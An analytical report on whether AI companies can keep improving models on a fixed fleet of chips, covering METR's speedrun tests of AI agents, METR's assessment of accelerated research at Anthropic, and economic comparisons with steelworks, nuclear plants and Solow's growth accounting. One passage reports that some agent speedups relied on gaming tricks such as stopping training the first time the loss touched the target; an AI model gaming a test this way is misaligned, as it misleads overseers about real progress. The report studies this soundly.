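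To estimate what people could achieve, METR asked the two contributors about six of their records. These had taken about 140 hours and reduced training time by 9.8% in total. METR combined this with the AI model's estimates, assumed pay of $150 an hour, and put the human cost of a 1% speedup at roughly $2,500.

METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had continuous access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and GPU time. METR retested the agents' solutions because random variation in training times can make a useless change look like an improvement. The retests showed no real progress by GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, sped up training by about 1.5% and 1%.

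The results are sensitive to the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the highest of these figures is much smaller than the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. Some of the rest relied on tricks such as stopping the first time the loss touched the target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the agent found by studying how long each training step took.

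Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, whereas METR considered the human contributors' GPU costs small enough to ignore. METR attributes much of this to an inefficient setup. Heavy experimentation matters for a fixed fleet because an agent that replaces human thought with repeated trials uses more compute, which the company cannot buy. The amount is still trivial for a model this small, since using all 32 GPUs for five days would take 3,840 GPU-hours, or less than three minutes of the imagined fleet's time. Repeated trials would use far more compute with larger models.

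METR measured agents working alone, so the test does not show how much agents help human researchers. The models it tested have since been surpassed, and the measure stops working once agents are better value than people at every budget.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI-assisted research inside a leading company comes from *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free tokens, and could remove confidential information from the published report.

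METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That finding is hard to reconcile with a model in which compute growth alone determines the pace of progress, unless Anthropic greatly increased the share of its compute that went to experiments.

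The size of the acceleration is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration could be larger or smaller, depending on which early models the index underrated most. Overall, METR judges the factor to be about two, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

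Even a factor of two is more than many people expected. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a survey in which experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

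AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer increased at about the same time, so the effects are difficult to separate.

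Employees' own estimates suggest a much larger effect than the benchmarks do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found these answers difficult to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person per day implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his calculation depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old.

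Karthik Tadepalli offers a different explanation that bears directly on fixed hardware. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration at Anthropic is below 50%. The exact share is uncertain because he infers the increase in compute partly from the company's incentives. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out that increase, because training runs could have grown at the usual rate while compute for experiments grew faster.

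METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this judgement, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Outsiders cannot check the judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The most important limitation is that neither this study nor the speedrun shows how AI-assisted research would progress under a real freeze. Anthropic's compute was not frozen during the study, and in the speedrun agents could rent GPUs and contributors could use new outside research.

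Greenblatt's formula at least gives an estimate of how much a freeze might slow progress. If research labour doubled but R&D compute stayed the same, progress would speed up by a factor of 1.46 instead of 2. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times as much labour. On a fixed fleet, AI researchers would also have to share chips with their own experiments. If AI supplied all the labour and its output rose in proportion to the chips it used, the best split under this formula would be 55% of the research chips for AI researchers and 45% for experiments.

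## Where comparisons with factories and machines fail

Factories have also raised their output without adding machines. The best-known case is the Horndal steelworks in central Sweden. From 1935 to 1950 its owners did little more than repair or replace broken equipment, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Yet output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year, or 35% in total. The economist Erik Lundberg reported the case in 1961, and a year later Kenneth Arrow attributed the gain to learning from experience.

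Experience may not explain all of the 2% annual growth in output per hour at Horndal. *Small steps for workers, a giant leap for productivity* (Hendel and Spiegel, 2013) cites later research that credits small changes to the equipment, better organisation and harder work. The 2% also measures output per hour of work rather than per machine, so if Horndal's workers had put in fewer hours each year, the works could have recorded the same growth without producing any more steel.

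Hendel and Spiegel's own case is closer to a fixed fleet. They studied a steelmaker's melt shop that kept the same furnace from January 1997 to September 2008 and roughly doubled its daily output. The shop melts scrap in batches called heats, so

**output per day = share of time running × heats per full day of running × tons per heat**

All three factors rose. Capital investments explained about 15% of the increase, and a pay incentive for workers explained another 18%. Hendel and Spiegel could not link the rest to any recorded change, but the managers thought it came from constant experimentation, for instance with how workers fed scrap into the furnace.

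American nuclear power is a larger example. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full capacity. The figures in the table come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *Monthly Energy Review* (2018).

| | 1990 | 2010 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 112 | 104 | 0.93 |
| Average capacity per reactor (megawatts) | 890 | 973 | 1.09 |
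| Capacity factor | 66.0% | 91.1% | 1.38 |
| Output (million megawatt-hours) | 577 | 807 | 1.40 |

Output per reactor rose by half in 20 years, or about 2% a year, mostly because reactors ran more of the time. EIA's *Despite closures, U.S. nuclear electricity generation in 2018 surpassed its previous peak* (2019) credits shorter refuelling stops and modifications that raised the capacity of existing reactors.

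Like a chip's utilisation, a nuclear plant's capacity factor has a ceiling. The US average was still 91% in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. nuclear industry*, so running more of the time could raise output by at most another 10%. The ceiling also depends on the official rating, as it does for chips. EIA estimated a capacity factor of 100.7% for January 2018, probably because it compared winter output with capacity rated for summer. Jovanovic (1995) expects limits of this kind in general. Experience can raise the productivity of a single process by several hundred per cent, but the gain is probably bounded, so long-run growth has to come from invention.

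### New machines and better use of old ones

Economists call progress embodied when a company has to buy new equipment to benefit from it, and disembodied when it improves the output of equipment the company already has. Solow's *After “Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function”* (2001) gives the jet engine as an example of embodied progress, since it could not raise productivity until airlines bought jet aircraft.

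For accelerators, higher peak FLOP/s from a new generation is embodied progress, while better algorithms and higher utilisation are disembodied. A company that must keep its existing chips can benefit only from disembodied progress. Number formats fall in between, since an H100 owner can switch to 8-bit training but not to 4-bit. Solow mentions hearing of a similar case in chemical engineering, where engineers design much of their technology to fit old plants.

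Solow also describes two economies that look the same in total output and price indexes, because the cost of productive capacity falls in both. In one, factories need less labour each year to build the same machine, so machines get cheaper. In the other, a machine always takes the same labour to build, but each new model produces more.

If the price of an H100 halved and no faster chip appeared, performance per dollar would double, but a company with a fixed fleet of 100,000 chips would gain no computing power. The 49% annual growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured therefore suits a company with a fixed budget, not one with a fixed number of chips. It is also far above the rate of about 4% a year that Solow cites for American capital goods in the decades after the Second World War, measured by the fall in their quality-adjusted price relative to consumer goods.

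### Measuring progress as what is left over

To measure disembodied progress across a whole economy, Solow proposed in 1957 to subtract the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of output:

**growth of A = growth of output − s_K × growth of capital − s_L × growth of labour**

A is productivity, and s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Hulten's *Total Factor Productivity* (2001) reports that in American private business from 1948 to 1996, output grew 3.4% a year, capital services 3.7% and labour 1.4%. If capital earns a third of income, 3.4 − (1/3 × 3.7) − (2/3 × 1.4) leaves about 1.2% a year. This remainder is the Solow residual. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance", because it also contains measurement errors and the effect of anything the statistics left out.

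Most estimates of algorithmic progress from published models are residuals too. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, subtracted the growth in training compute from the growth in effective compute. Controlled experiments such as the NanoGPT speedrun instead measure the gain directly.

The AI version has a weakness that Solow's lacks, because no market price shows how much an extra unit of training compute adds to a model's capability. Solow could take his weights from income shares, assuming that each input earns the value of what it adds to output. Hulten notes that this assumption fails when companies can charge more than their costs, but income shares still provide a number. AI researchers have to estimate compute's contribution from a few families of models, and the estimates vary widely from one family to another.

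Early growth models made technological progress a function of time, "like Moore's Law", as Geanakoplos writes in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. Date terms in scaling laws treat algorithmic progress the same way. Both can fit the past well without showing why progress happened, so they are little help in predicting how a freeze on chips would affect it.

### What a residual can hide

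During the Second World War, American shipyards rapidly reduced the labour needed to build Liberty ships, a class of cargo ship, and economists came to treat this as a classic case of learning by doing. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used records in the National Archives to assemble new data on the shipyards' investment and the quality of the ships. Including the investment changed his estimates of how much the shipbuilders had learned. According to Hendel and Spiegel, much of the gain that others had attributed to learning came from massive, unmeasured capital improvements. Fractures were also more common in ships built faster and with less labour, so counting ships alone overstated the improvement in productivity.

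A residual calculated for AI, like one calculated for factories, can include unmeasured investment and errors in measuring quality. The unmeasured investment includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and teacher models, and tuning a model to well-known tests makes its quality look higher than it is.

Hulten (1992), in *Growth Accounting When Technical Change Is Embodied in Capital*, shows that improvements in equipment also end up in the residual when statisticians fail to adjust capital for quality, and attributes about 20% of residual growth to better equipment. An analyst who recorded chip-hours instead of FLOP would make this mistake on a much larger scale, because faster chips would look like better algorithms.

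National statistics generally count research staff and their equipment as inputs, so in principle Solow's residual captures only improvements that come free. Training compute, however, excludes the experiments that led to the training method, so the 3× annual gain measured for language models up to 2023 was partly a return on research budgets. A company would have to keep funding that research to get a similar rate.

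Solow describes later work on his residual as "whittling away" at it by linking one part after another to something measurable. Patel and Han's experiment with old and new training data did this for algorithmic progress, but only for small models.

### Answers do not add up like steel

A steel mill that doubles its output makes twice as much steel of about the same quality. An AI model's answers differ in quality, and many weak answers may not replace a strong one.

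Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct solution, which is useful if a computer can check them. Without a check, the company might choose the most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 101 attempts will be right only about 2% of the time. If the model never solves the problem, extra attempts don't help.

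Workshops can face a similar difficulty. If a part has to be accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre and the lathes are accurate only to a tenth of a millimetre, the workshop can make thousands of parts and measure them until it finds one that is accurate enough. Most industrial output does not require this kind of search, but the problem is common in AI.

Economists have dealt with changes in computer quality for decades. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, describe how William Nordhaus priced computation instead of computers. He rated each machine by the number of standardised operations it performed per second and converted its purchase price to an hourly cost, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $10,000 computer therefore cost about $1 an hour. If the next year's model cost the same and ran twice as fast, the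 price of computation would have halved.

Nordhaus rejected the usual alternative, hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. The features that make a computer fast keep changing, and so does their value.

Coyle and Hampton extended his series with a family of standard tests called SPEC. The tests change every few years, so they linked the versions through machines that had taken more than one, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index links tests through models. They also found that measured progress depends on the choice of test. From about 2005, single-task speed improved more slowly, but the number of tasks computers could complete in a given time kept growing at the old rate until about 2015 because manufacturers had begun adding processor cores. Eight cores can finish eight jobs at once without finishing any of them sooner. AI companies face the same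 choice between total tokens per chip and speed for each user.

Small errors in quality adjustment can build up over long periods. Hulten cites an official commission that found that missed quality improvements had caused American consumer price inflation to be overstated by 0.6 percentage points a year. Applying that correction back to 1774 would lower average income in that year from $765 to $202 in 1992 prices, a figure he considers dubiously small. Estimates of algorithmic gains are uncertain by far more than 0.6 points a year, so a total compounded over a decade deserves even more suspicion.

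### When effective compute is undefined

Calculating effective compute requires estimating how much compute the old method would have needed, but sometimes no amount would have been enough. For example, a program that predicts each word from only the two words before it cannot use a name from the previous page, however much text it trains on. A model that can read the whole page can achieve a loss below this program's minimum.

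Gundlach and colleagues' curve for small Transformers, L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093), can illustrate what happens near such a floor. Suppose an old method follows this curve exactly, its floor of 1.9 comes from the method itself, and a new method has no such floor.

| Loss the new method reaches | Compute the old method would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 2.0 | 4 × 10^31 |
| 1.95 | 6 × 10^34 |
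| 1.91 | 2 × 10^42 |
| 1.9 or lower | No amount is enough |

The imagined fleet would need about 50 million years to finish the run in the third row. In the last row, the compute-equivalent gain doesn't exist. The gains in the rows just above it are finite but nearly useless, because a tiny change in the assumed floor would change them enormously.

OpenAI recognised the problem in its study of AlexNet, noting that the breakthrough behind a new capability may reduce the resources needed from "totally infeasible" to "merely high", and that such breakthroughs probably represent more conceptual progress than later savings in compute do. A company that makes such a breakthrough can report what its models have become able to do, then adopt the new method as the reference algorithm. The measured gain then restarts from 1, and the series excludes the earlier jump.

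Industrial statistics also measure new capabilities poorly. No number of propeller aircraft could carry a passenger at the speed of a jet, for example. Hulten quotes Nordhaus's conclusion, from a study of lighting, that official figures "miss the most important technological revolutions in economic history". But economists can value a new capability in money, because travellers' choices between slow and fast flights show how much the difference is worth to them. Effective compute is a physical quantity and provides no similar way to value new capabilities.

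### Copying, clusters and reuse

When programmers find a way to save 1% of a chip's time, they can apply it to every chip of the same type with almost no further work. The same work therefore frees the equivalent of 1,000 chips on the imagined fleet, but less than a tenth of a chip on an eight-chip server. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had to modify their reactors plant by plant. Between 2010 and 2018 they added 2.0 gigawatts this way, or about 2% of their reactors' total capacity.

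Factories also copy designs and recipes, but a company that copies a better furnace still has to build it and train people to run it. Software is cheaper and faster to copy. This affects measurement because a company can copy in a day an improvement that took others years to develop. The improvement raises the company's output per chip but doesn't show that its own researchers have become more productive.

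Output per chip also depends on how many chips work together. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so serving the model from the chips' own memory requires at least nine H100s. Dividing the output of nine chips by nine gives an average that doesn't measure what one chip could do alone.

Economies of scale and bottlenecks cause the same problem in industry. In Hendel and Spiegel's melt shop, the smallest of several capacities limits each batch of steel, so a larger furnace would be wasted if the casting machine could not keep up. Growth accounting can handle this because, as Hulten explains, Solow's residual does not require output to rise in proportion to inputs, provided that economists have an independent measure of the return on capital. The remedy is simpler when the number of chips is fixed, because the company can compare the fleet with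 its own past, as long as the links between the chips have not changed.

Training complicates the comparison further because the company trains a model once and may use it billions of times. If the 100-day run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP produces a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, at two operations per parameter. After a billion answers, the training compute per answer is still about 1,750 times the compute for the answer itself. After 1.75 trillion answers, the two are equal, and the total compute per answer has fallen by a factor of almost 900 with the same chips and algorithms.

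An AI company can spread a model's training compute over the model's use, much as a carmaker spreads the cost of a new design over the cars it sells. The accounting can follow Solow's two imaginary economies, each of which has one sector that makes machines and another that uses them to make consumer goods. A fixed fleet of accelerators does both jobs, since training produces a model and serving uses it. The company can treat the model as a capital good and record its training compute as an investment, which it writes off when a better model replaces it.

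### Products that improve their own production

An AI model can help improve the methods used to produce the next model, whereas steel billets do not make a melt shop more productive. As a small example, GPT-5.6 Sol contributed to the work that cut OpenAI's serving costs. Machine tools are the closest industrial equivalent, because a workshop can use a good lathe to make parts for a better one.

People have to design a better lathe, but an AI model can help improve AI by proposing a design, writing the code and running the test. In Jovanovic's terms, it can contribute to invention, the source of growth that continues after experience with a single process stops producing gains. OpenAI's 2020 post describes a weaker form of feedback that doesn't require AI models to do research. More efficient algorithms let people run more experiments in the same time, which is somewhat like giving them more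 compute.

This feedback makes it harder to separate inputs from the residual. If a company uses a third of its chips to run AI researchers, and they discover a method with a gain of 2, the usual accounting attributes the whole gain to algorithms. But part of it was a return on hardware, since a company with fewer chips might not have found the method.

AI's role in improving AI is so far only a difference of degree, since people still do much of the research and have also long used machine tools to build better ones. It would become a difference of kind if AI did all the research, because the product would then determine how fast it improves. Copying, clusters, reuse and most changes in quality are also differences of degree, which economists already know how to handle in other industries. The comparison fails completely only when the old method could never have done what the new one does,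 however many machines ran it, because there is then no old output per machine to compare against.
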